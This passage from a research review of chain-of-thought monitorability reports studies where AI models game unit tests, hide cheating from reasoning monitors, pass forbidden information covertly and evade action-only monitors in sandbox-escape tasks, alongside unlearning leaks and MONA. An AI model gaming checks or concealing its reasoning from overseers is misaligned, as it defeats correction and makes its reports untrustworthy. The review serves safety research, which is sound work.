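They then restarted training from the base model, with the description in the prompt for half of the responses. They updated the model as if no prompt had contained the description, so it learned to write about the reward without being told about it. They left the description out for the other half to provide a contrast. In early experiments with the description in every prompt, nearly all the reasoning mentioned the reward, in good and bad responses alike, so training did not favour reasoning that mentioned it.

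The table gives averages over the three models, before and after the change.

| Task | Hack rate | Intervention score | Score for revealing the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.00 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |
| All tasks | 0.87 → 0.79 | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.59 |

The average gains were 24 and 42 points on a 100-point scale, and the average true positive rate rose from 18% to 85%. The method made the hacking visible but didn't stop it. In the coding task, for example, one model now wrote "We need to produce buggy solution".

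The intervention score rose less for coding because a model that tries to fail some of the tests may fail all of them. The scoring rules don't count that as a hack, so a monitor that correctly spots the attempt loses points. In the judging task, many of the false alarms were real errors by the monitor. The true reward favoured an exact tie, and when control models learned to write that they should give equal scores regardless of quality, the monitor flagged them for doing what their developer wanted.

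No judge scored the reasoning in this method. Outcome-level rewards can therefore produce either informative or uninformative reasoning, depending on what the model writes before the rewarded outputs.

### Forgetting facts in the answer but not in the reasoning

Research on unlearning more directly compares training on answers with training on reasoning. Unlearning trains a model to lose selected information, such as facts about a person or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. It usually uses supervised losses, which have a separate term for each token, so a developer can leave out the reasoning tokens and train directly on only the answer tokens. The reasoning can then change only because the same weights produce both. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the penalty on the answer normally multiplies the terms for the reasoning tokens too.

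In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) built a test about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions on each and a written chain of thought for every answer. They taught this material to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, then trained it to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Some versions of this training used gradient ascent to make the original answer, the original reasoning or both less likely. Others trained the model to produce a replacement, such as "I don't know".

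The table shows the results for forgetting 1% of the authors. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Training | Answers forgotten | Reasoning forgotten | Other knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the answer | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Gradient ascent on the reasoning | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gradient ascent on both | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| "I don't know" as the answer | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
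| Uncertain reasoning, then "I don't know" | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Training the model to answer "I don't know" removed the unwanted content from most of the answers but almost none of the reasoning. With 1% of the authors, which is only two people, gradient ascent on the reasoning looks better than gradient ascent on the answer in every column, perhaps because the model needs its reasoning to reconstruct the answer. With 10%, each method did better on the part it targeted. Gradient ascent on the answer scored 0.58 on answers and 0.13 on reasoning, while gradient ascent on the reasoning scored 0.33 and 0.31.

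A later paper, *GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), also found that supervising the answer or the reasoning mainly affects the part supervised. The researchers rewrote a model's disclosures as reasoning that becomes uncertain and ends in a refusal. They trained a short sequence of extra input tokens to make the model respond this way, then trained the model to do so without them. In tests of the first stage, supervising only the answer gave forgetting scores of 0.79 for answers and 0.14 for reasoning, while supervising only the reasoning gave 0.36 and 0.60. The complete method scored 0.84 and 0.62, so some of the information it was meant to remove still appeared in the reasoning.

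The pattern is similar for hazardous knowledge. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, started with an existing method that trains the model's internal activity on unwanted text towards a random pattern. They tested it on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. A language model sorted each chain of thought into one of four categories: irrelevant content, relevant knowledge, correct elimination of a wrong option, and support for the right answer. All but the first counted as leaks.

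| Model and training | Correct answers | Reasoning that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before unlearning | 61.8% | 72.5% |
| 8B, existing method | 30.7% | 19.7% |
| 8B, reasoning added to training | 30.9% | 1.0% |
| 14B, before unlearning | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| 14B, existing method | 30.6% | 31.2% |
| 14B, reasoning added to training | 30.7% | 0.0% |

The existing method trains on hazardous text, not on answers, so this isn't a clean comparison of outcome-level and process-level signals. But it shows that answer accuracy can fall close to the 25% expected from guessing while a fifth to a third of the reasoning still leaks. The leak measure is strict because it counts reasoning that rules out even one wrong option, which a model might do with ordinary knowledge.

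### When the reasoning breaks

Wang and colleagues' new method, R²MU, applies the random-pattern training to the reasoning as well. An extra term in the loss keeps the model's activity on mathematical reasoning close to the original. The 8B model's accuracy fell to zero on all three reasoning tests without this term, but averaged 52.6% with it, compared with 52.7% before unlearning.

Those tests used questions unrelated to the removed material. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tested R²MU on questions about the removed material itself. On the R-TOFU questions, its answers never leaked that material and its reasoning almost never did, but it got these near-perfect forgetting scores because between 95% and 100% of its responses had collapsed into unreadable text. In the paper's example, the model repeats fragments of text, never finishes its reasoning and gives no answer.

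Yan and colleagues found the same problem when they scored how natural models' responses were after unlearning. The models scored about 0.98 before unlearning. After unlearning with R²MU, an 8B model scored 0.02 to 0.03, while a 14B model was less damaged and scored 0.17 to 0.30.

Other methods avoid collapse by giving the model something coherent to write. In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) have the model invent a different answer and a chain of thought that leads to it, then train it to prefer this response to its current one. They object to refusals partly because a consistent refusal can tell an attacker which information the developer removed. Maccoby and Wang leave the weights unchanged and use a system that checks each sentence as the model reasons, cuts the text at the first leak and steers the rest towards a refusal. *STaR* (2026) also intervenes during reasoning without changing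 the weights. Both systems suppress the information without removing it, so anyone who can run the model without them can still get it.

### Does a leak show that the model still knows?

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, tested whether a fact that remains in the reasoning but not in the answer shows that unlearning hid the fact without removing it. They taught a 7-billion-parameter model about 60 invented authors and trained it to restate each author's biography in its reasoning before answering. They then trained it to unlearn the authors, applying the loss only to the answer tokens. Finally, they gave the model the first six tokens of a distinctive phrase about each author and checked whether it produced the whole phrase.

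After unlearning, the phrase appeared in 60% of answers, down from 100%, but in 83% of the chains of thought. To investigate the gap, the researchers kept the weights fixed and replaced the model's reasoning with a short neutral sentence. The phrase then appeared in 37% of answers, and in 20% when they left the reasoning empty, which suggests that some answers had depended on the biography in the reasoning. But in a second training run with a different random seed, the same replacements raised the rate to between 98% and 100%.

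Li and colleagues conclude that a gap between answers and reasoning neither proves nor rules out hidden memory in the weights. The model may be repeating a template that the unlearning loss never touched. The measurement can also fail simply because a model omits the marker that ends its reasoning. Another model often did this, so the software counted almost all of its output as the answer and reported leaks in 8% of the chains of thought, while the phrase appeared in every answer.

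Clean reasoning doesn't prove that a model has forgotten something either. Yoon and colleagues found that some models appeared to have forgotten the authors when they reasoned normally, but gave the supposedly forgotten answers again when the researchers made them skip their reasoning or keep it very short. One of these models had learned to write "I don't know" in both its reasoning and its answer.

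### Leaking reasoning and quiet reasoning

Whether it is worse for reasoning to reveal unwanted content or to stop mentioning it depends on what the developer wants to remove and who can read the reasoning. If the developer wants to remove a private fact or a dangerous instruction, a chain of thought that reveals it to users does the harm directly, and showing users only the answer reduces that risk. If the developer wants to stop the model cheating on tests, reasoning that mentions the cheating does no harm and alerts a monitor. Guan and colleagues found that monitors reading only the chain of thought did much better than monitors reading only the model's actions and final answers. Penalising the reasoning as well would risk losing this evidence.

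The usual measures for the two problems reward opposite results. An empty chain of thought scores perfectly for not leaking, but it gives a monitor that relies on it nothing to detect if the model still misbehaves. A chain of thought consisting only of "Output code" would also pass any test for leaked information, even though the program that follows may contain a deliberate bug. A fall in leaks alone therefore doesn't show whether the model stopped using the information, stopped writing about it or stopped producing coherent text.

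Fluent replacement reasoning makes it harder to judge whether a model still has the information. Readers can see that something is wrong when reasoning collapses, but they get no such sign when the model has learned to write plausible uncertainty, as in *GUARD*, or a coherent path to an invented answer, as in *CiPO*.

Reinforcement learning could use the same mask as unlearning, so that a penalty on the answer applies only to the answer tokens. In the worked example, this would remove the direct pressure against candid thoughts, and the model would have to reduce the penalty by changing its answers. The model would also no longer be able to learn from the penalty which reasoning leads to good answers, and its reasoning could still change through the shared weights. The reasoning would plausibly remain candid, since in the unlearning experiments it kept much of the removed information when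 the loss covered only the answer. But those experiments used supervised training to remove facts, and a habit such as cheating may respond differently.

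## What happens when the reasoning itself is penalised?

Reasoning models that cheat often write down their plan first. A developer can treat this text as evidence or penalise the model for writing it. Such a penalty is a process-level signal. This line of research began with *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) first measured how well cheating could be detected from the reasoning, then made the reward depend partly on that reasoning.

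### How much the reasoning gave away

The researchers were training a frontier reasoning model, from the same family as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, on programming tasks where its code had to pass unit tests. The model discovered two cheats that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip the tests. The researchers could find uses of both cheats afterwards with a simple text search, so they could count how many a monitor had caught.

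The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model prompted to look for cheating. One version read only the monitored model's actions and outputs, and the other also read its chain of thought. Precision in the table is the share of the monitor's flags that matched one of the two cheats.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both cheats together | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
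| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The precision figures are rough because the monitors were designed to flag any misbehaviour, and a correct flag for a different cheat counts as a false positive here. The model cheated in many different ways. In one task, it found a compiled copy of the reference solution that should have been removed, decompiled it and copied the code. In another, it replaced parts of pandas, a data-analysis library, with a fake version and deleted or hollowed out 19 other files until the tests passed. Its reasoning on one task included the words "Let's hack".

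### Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward

For the main experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced agent on similar tasks. They told it not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. A program counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed every test but failed at least one after the program undid the agent's changes to the tests. This count is a lower bound on cheating, since an agent can also cheat by writing the expected answers into its code.

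The baseline agent earned its reward by passing all the tests. It quickly learned that editing them was easier than fixing the code, and it cheated more as training went on. By the halfway point, a GPT-4o monitor that saw only the chain of thought caught almost every case of cheating. The agent had become more open about what it was doing, which made its cheating easier for the same monitor to catch.

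A second agent earned the reward only if it passed all the tests without triggering this monitor:

R = pass × (1 − flag),

where pass and flag are each 0 or 1. Throughout training, this agent solved more tasks honestly than the baseline, and it cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) summarises the result by saying that the penalty doesn't stop most of the misbehaviour.

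In one published example of concealed reasoning, the agent had to fix a program that increased a counter at the wrong time. Its reasoning discussed where the increase happened and proposed a fix, "or test adapted to behavior". The agent then deleted the test's check. A careful reader might take the quoted words as a warning, though they look much like an ordinary debugging note. Baker and colleagues point out that when one monitor fails, the text may still contain information that a better monitor could use. GPT-4o's near-zero recall therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning held no trace of the cheating.

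The experiment compares an outcome-level signal with the same signal plus a penalty on the reasoning. It doesn't compare penalising cheating in the finished code with penalising it in the reasoning, because the baseline agent received no penalty for cheating. A third agent, penalised whenever the program detected edited tests, would have allowed that comparison.

Baker and colleagues compared the penalty with using the monitor as a filter after training. The agent makes up to 32 attempts at a task, and the system submits the first one that the monitor accepts. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more honest solutions than the baseline under this filter, and cheated no more often. From about a quarter of the way through training, the penalised agent's cheating solutions got past the filter much more often, while the baseline's rate stayed low.

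The filter can leave the developer without a solution. Midway through training, the baseline agent often failed to produce any attempt that the monitor would accept. If a monitor rejects 95% of an agent's attempts, for example, it will reject 32 in a row about 19% of the time. When the monitor rejects every attempt, the developer at least knows that something is wrong.

### Why light pressure helps and heavy pressure backfires

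The same penalty can first reduce cheating and then hide it, as in this invented example. An agent can work honestly, cheat and say so in its reasoning, or cheat without saying so.

| Strategy | Passes the tests | Monitor flags it | Average reward without penalty | Average reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 30% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Candid cheating | 95% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
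| Quiet cheating | 80% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Suppose each round of training multiplies each strategy's share of attempts by one plus its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. With the penalty, the shares change as follows.

| Rounds of training | Honest work | Candid cheating | Quiet cheating | Attempts flagged | Cheating caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 47% | 93% |
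| 5 | 70% | 23% | 6% | 23% | 76% |
| 10 | 65% | 7% | 27% | 8% | 24% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.1% | 89% | 5% | 5% |

Quiet cheating gets the highest reward from the first round, but it starts out so rare that honest work initially replaces most of the lost candid cheating. After five rounds, the agent cheats in 30% of attempts instead of 50%. After 20 rounds, it cheats in 90% of attempts, and the monitor misses nearly all of it. Without the penalty, the agent would be cheating candidly more than 99% of the time by then.

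The example leaves out that real agents also get better at honest work, which makes quiet cheating less attractive. Baker and colleagues' penalised agent ended up cheating less than the baseline, whereas the agent in the example ends up cheating almost all the time.

In this example, cheating is rarest after seven rounds, at about 28% of attempts. Baker and colleagues say that a developer with a reliable measure of cheating could stop training early and keep the benefit. The monitor's alarms can't show when to stop, because they keep falling even after cheating starts to rise again. In the experiment, the researchers could detect that rise because they had set up tasks with a cheat that a program could detect. Developers training on harder and more varied tasks may have no such check. This is why OpenAI advises against strong pressure on the reasoning of frontier models and recommends extreme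 caution even with light pressure.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning in a small training run, which Google did not use for any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

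If the signs of hacking rise in proportion to the number of hacks, these figures imply that there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, which was still nearly two-thirds of the total. This is much milder than the near-total concealment in OpenAI's experiment. The 61% fall in vocabulary also overstates what a monitor would lose, since one telling phrase can be enough to flag an attempt.

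In a comparable run where Google hid the thoughts, apparently from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the thoughts caused the decline in mentions. It is good evidence for that, but it doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the rise in hacking. Hacking can increase during reinforcement learning without a penalty on the reasoning, as it did for Baker and colleagues' baseline agent.

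According to Yan and Hewitt, several other teams, including Skaf and colleagues (2025), have found that training against a monitor can make a model's reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

### Accidental exposure with no clear harm

Anthropic and OpenAI have also accidentally let graders see models' reasoning during training, and nobody has shown that this did serious damage. Letting a grader see the reasoning puts less pressure on it than penalising it does, because the grader's score may not depend on the reasoning.

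*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes three incidents in which Anthropic exposed models' reasoning to the reward during training. The largest affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same technical error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, but these were concentrated near the end of training. Unclear priorities about whether to keep the reasoning out of the reward seem to have caused the third incident, which involved Opus 4.

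Redwood argues that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have caught the largest error. Such an audit would find at least one faulty episode about 99.98% of the time if 8% of episodes were faulty, but only about 1% of the time if 0.01% were. A developer can also test for exposure automatically by changing only the reasoning in a trajectory and checking whether the reward changes.

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built a system to scan its training for graders that could see the reasoning, and found it had made the same mistake. In the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, such graders scored 1.5% of the trajectories.

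OpenAI looked for damage and found no clear sign of it. Giving the grader access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on its scores. The monitorability score that Guan and colleagues developed stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. Further experiments deliberately put pressure on other properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and these properties did not change after various amounts of training. All but one of these experiments applied pressure to more samples than the accident did for any released model.

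Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Its author judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the accidental grading would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare or too weak for these measurements to detect.

Suppose the model's reasoning mentions a misaligned wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalises only those. That would be 1.5% × 0.1% of all trajectories, or 15 in a million. (The review gives ten times this figure, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to leave out such remarks without changing the rest of its reasoning. The monitorability score would then stay the same, because it measures whether the reasoning reveals other kinds of behaviour.

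The comparison of graders isn't sensitive enough to rule this out either. A grader with access to the reasoning and one without it agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access and had slightly different prompts. Redwood considers it plausible that the latter two disagree 3% of the time, so an additional 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning would be hard to detect.

A pressure that is too weak to measure in each trajectory can still add up over a very large training run. As an illustration, Redwood assumes that training used ten trillion tokens, that 1.5% of the trajectories were affected and that the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in 1% of those:

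10¹³ × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 × 10⁹.

This would put pressure on the reasoning in the equivalent of 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks this could plausibly exceed the amount of training in almost all research on how quickly such pressure damages monitorability. The calculation assumes that weak pressure on many samples has the same effect as strong pressure on proportionally fewer, which Redwood acknowledges is not well established.

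The review's author sees perhaps a 3% chance that the exposure made the models suppress mentions of power-seeking goals, or something similarly concerning. Even then, the reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do something damaging, but the developer would lose the earlier warning that the models had such goals.

Indirect training pressure on the chain of thought may threaten monitorability more than accidental exposure does. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of training that in effect optimises against the chain of thought. He suspects that most of this pressure is indirect, because the models don't sharply separate their thinking from their output, so training on one affects the other. A developer can also pass the problem on by training a new model on the outputs of an older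 one whose reasoning is already less informative.

### When is a penalty on reasoning harmless?

Yan and Hewitt cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning can become obfuscated when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. Baker and colleagues' tasks contain such a conflict, because the tests reward cheating and the monitor penalises writing about it. The agent can pass the tests and avoid the penalty by cheating without writing about it.

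Mathematics usually has no such conflict, because a hidden mistake still tends to make the answer wrong. The good results of step-by-step feedback in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that a penalty would work on a behaviour that increases reward.

In the invented example, we can state the condition for safety exactly. Let p_h be the chance that honest work passes the tests, p_q the chance that quiet cheating passes, and f_q the share of quiet cheating that the monitor flags. Honest work earns more than quiet cheating only if

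p_q × (1 − f_q) < p_h.

With p_q = 0.8 and p_h = 0.3, the monitor must flag more than 62.5% of quiet cheating. A monitor that reads only the reasoning is unlikely to manage this, because quiet cheating is by definition not mentioned there. Baker and colleagues note that cheats as simple as the ones in their experiment could escape only because the monitor had no access to the agent's actions. But reading actions may not be enough. Their actions-only monitor caught the two cheats in the frontier run 60% of the time. If a monitor flagged quiet cheating at that rate, quiet cheating would still be slightly ahead, at 0.32 against 0.3.

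The condition can also hold because the cheat is too hard to do without written reasoning. If quiet cheating passed the tests only 30% of the time and the monitor flagged 5% of it, it would earn 0.285, slightly less than honest work. Baker and colleagues expect complicated cheats to be harder to conceal for this reason, so penalising the reasoning should do less harm when the behaviour needs a long written plan than when the model can delete a line from a test.

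Redwood Research likewise distinguishes a model's propensity to write something down from its need to do so. It expects training against the chain of thought mainly to reduce the propensity, and not to make the model much better at solving tasks without written reasoning. This is reassuring about complicated cheating, which the model would probably still need to work out in writing, but not about remarks the task doesn't require, such as a passing admission of a goal.

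Even a penalty unrelated to cheating may affect what a monitor can see. Some developers, for example, want the reasoning to comply with their usage policies so that they can show it to users. Baker and colleagues warn that training it to comply could hide harmful intentions. They suggest leaving the reasoning unrestricted and having a separate model write a summary for users. This removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but some pressure can return if users see the summaries when choosing between responses and the developer trains on their choices. A penalty on length, meant to save money, could also leave less text to monitor, although the researchers had not seen this become a problem.

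They also raise the possibility of supervising only part of the chain of thought, but did not test it. Information could still move between the supervised and unsupervised parts, and the same weights would produce both, so a developer would have to check whether the unsupervised part still revealed the model's reasoning.

### Using the reasoning to repair the reward

A developer can learn from the reasoning without penalising it. In the frontier run, Baker and colleagues used the monitor's flags to find and fix bugs in the training tasks. After they fixed the bugs behind the two widespread cheats, the rate of each fell quickly.

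In the invented example, fixing the bug stops both candid and quiet cheating from passing the tests. Both then earn nothing, while honest work still earns 0.3, so the condition for safety holds however poor the monitor is. The penalty on reasoning had removed the incentive only for candid cheating. The developer still reads the intermediate steps, but the training signal depends only on outcomes, and the agent has no direct reason to hide its plans.

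However, developers can fix only the bugs they find. Suppose a set of tasks contains 100 exploitable bugs, and the developer finds and fixes 95 of them by reading the agent's reasoning. Only cheats that exploit the other five still earn a reward, so further training reinforces cheats that the reasoning doesn't reveal. Baker and colleagues describe this as a very small pressure towards concealment and had found no evidence of it in practice. It is weaker than the pressure from penalising the reasoning, because a cheat that relies on a fixed bug earns no reward even if the agent hides it. The agent drifts towards concealment only if it moves on to a bug the developer hasn't found.

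Repairs also take work, and an agent that is good at finding bugs will keep finding new ones. A developer might instead penalise outputs using a monitor that has no access to the reasoning, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that this too can stop bad behaviour from showing in the chain of thought. Baker and colleagues argue that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as a model that is slightly less capable or more expensive to run, to keep the reasoning usable as evidence.

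### Reasoning that the model doesn't write

A penalty on the chain of thought can directly affect only what the model writes there. In its study of the model lifecycle, OpenAI found that models with better initial training need to write less. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning.

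This makes a penalty riskier as well as narrower. Suppose a model can carry out a certain cheat without written reasoning 30% of the time, and its successor can do so 50% of the time. If honest work still succeeds 30% of the time, the monitor would have to flag more than 40% of the successor's cheating without written reasoning for honest work to succeed more often. A penalty that did no harm to one model could therefore teach the next to conceal its cheating, even if the training stayed the same. In practice the successor would probably also be better at honest work, so the outcome depends on which ability improves faster.

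AISI found that recent models are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when someone asks them to. OpenAI had earlier described models' poor control over their own reasoning as reassuring for safety. The ability also varies between developers. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this control than all current models, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet. A high score shows that a model can shape its reasoning on request. It isn't evidence that the model hides anything unprompted, but it does suggest that the model would have less to learn under a penalty before it could do so.

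Monitoring a model's actions does not fully make up for losing its visible reasoning. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed-off computer environments), recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. The reward also becomes harder to repair, because developers who rely on the chain of thought to find bugs will find fewer when the model can exploit them without writing about them.

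## Does judging each action stop an agent from misbehaving?

An agent can misbehave through a series of actions that each look acceptable. A judge who scores the actions one at a time may approve all of them, and ordinary reinforcement learning then reinforces the whole series because it ends in a high reward. So judging each action isn't enough. It also matters whether an action gets credit for later rewards, and what the judge bases approval on.

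Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot gets a good rating for agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In multi-step reward hacking, an agent earns the high reward only by taking at least two steps of an undesired strategy. For example, an agent might write overly easy tests for its own code, which help it earn reward only once it has written the code.

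Multi-step hacks are harder to spot. There are far more possible sequences than possible actions, and an early action can make later evaluations less reliable. Even the judges that Fan and colleagues trained to find faulty steps located the first error in fewer than half of agent trajectories on average. Reinforcement learning can also find strategies that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The reward in Go is winning, so any move that helps to win is good, however baffling it looks. When the reward is flawed, a baffling action may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and the judge may be unable to tell which.

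### Removing the credit for later rewards

Developers can fix a reward only after someone notices that the agent is exploiting it. Farquhar and colleagues designed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to prevent hacks that the overseer can't detect.

In state s_i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

r(s_i, a) + E[γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + … + γ^{T−i} r_T].

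The first term is the reward for the action itself. The bracket contains the rewards for all later steps through the last step, T, each discounted by γ. E averages over possible outcomes. Myopic training sets γ to zero, which leaves only r(s_i, a).

An agent trained in this way would have no reason to prepare for anything, since preparation pays off later. MONA therefore adds a second score to the immediate reward:

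r_now(s_i, a) + r_approval(s_i, a).

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a handwritten rule or another model, but it must not base the estimate on the action's actual consequences. The agent can then learn to take preparatory steps, as long as the overseer can see why they are useful.

In this invented example, an agent writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them.

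| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Score for the code | What ordinary training counts | What myopic training counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

With the same scores from the judge, ordinary training favours the trivial tests, 1.9 to 1.6, while myopic training favours the thorough ones, 1.0 to 0.9. Myopic training then separately trains the agent to write the best code it can for whatever tests it has. For ordinary training to favour thorough tests, the judge would have to score the trivial ones below 0.6, which it would do only if it recognised them as a serious problem. Under myopic training, any score below 1.0 is enough. If the code's score counts towards the tests with a discount factor of γ, training already favours the trivial tests once γ is above 0.25.

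An agent has a control incentive over something if it could earn more reward by controlling that thing directly, counting only the rewards that training credits to its current action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent's action may still affect later rewards, but the agent gains nothing from this because training doesn't credit those rewards to that action.

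The theorem is about incentives and doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A MONA agent might take the first step of a hack because that step happens to score well, or because of a habit from earlier training. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for instance by convincing a human judge that the action will turn out well.

### Writing the tests and then the code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback on each step. The test-writing experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and simple Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. For each problem, the agent wrote ten test cases and then a program. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward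 was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

The researchers prompted the agent to act as a "bad programmer" because Google had already trained the model heavily on such problems, leaving little for further training to improve.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, its programs returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more reward in training, but the MONA agent's programs did better on separate, higher-quality tests. Both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, so MONA's success can't be explained by its agent never finding one.

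The score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the program. In the invented example, thorough tests would therefore score 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.6 = 0.7 in total, and trivial ones 0.1 × 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.09. Trivial tests would still score higher even if the judge gave them zero. A developer could give the judge's score more weight, but that alone wouldn't have solved the problem here because the judge didn't assess coverage.

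MONA's feedback also gave the agent no reason to prefer thorough tests to easy ones that were equally correct, so the variety in its tests probably came from how the model already wrote them. If so, MONA removed the pressure towards trivial tests without adding any towards good ones.

### Deciding on loans

In the loan experiment, the agent summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor read each summary and deducted up to 1 point for references to the applicant's nationality. The decision earned 1 point if it matched the label in the data and lost 1 point if it didn't.

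The researchers built the data so that an agent would score higher if it used nationality. The label was "accept" for every Welsh applicant and "reject" for every English one. Whether an applicant earned more than they spent predicted the label only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 on its decisions.

The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without using nationality. Yet the monitor's average step-level penalty stayed below 0.002 for both, so a developer looking only at that penalty would have thought both agents almost perfect. To check what caused the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's didn't change. The ordinary agent had learned to pass the applicant's nationality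 from the summary to the decision in a form the monitor didn't recognise.

Baker and colleagues found that training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal its reasoning, but the penalty for mentioning nationality doesn't seem to have caused the concealment here. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out of its summaries and still used it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality, that this habit shaped what it tried during training, and that the reward for the final decision then encouraged it to pass the information on covertly. If they're right, leaving out the penalty isn't enough to prevent this kind of concealment.

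### Blocking the camera

Longer sequences are expensive to study with language models, so the researchers also used a toy world, a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. It is supposed to push in only one box, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push in both boxes and score twice.

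The researchers calculated approval from how much each action helped with the intended task. With a horizon of one step, the agent did what they intended, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, at least one horizon gave good performance without hacking. Longer horizons were also safe when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera. In practice, a developer won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes and will have to guess cautiously.

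*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes exact figures from the data the original team released for a small neural network in this world. Under ordinary training, the network hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. Under MONA with ideal approval, it hacked the reward 0.0% of the time and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started with a network that always hacked and trained it with MONA. It stopped hacking and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a network starting from scratch. MONA can therefore remove an existing behaviour, at least in a tiny environment with an overseer that knows the right answer. We can't tell from this run whether a little ordinary training would bring the hacking back.

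### Where the approval comes from

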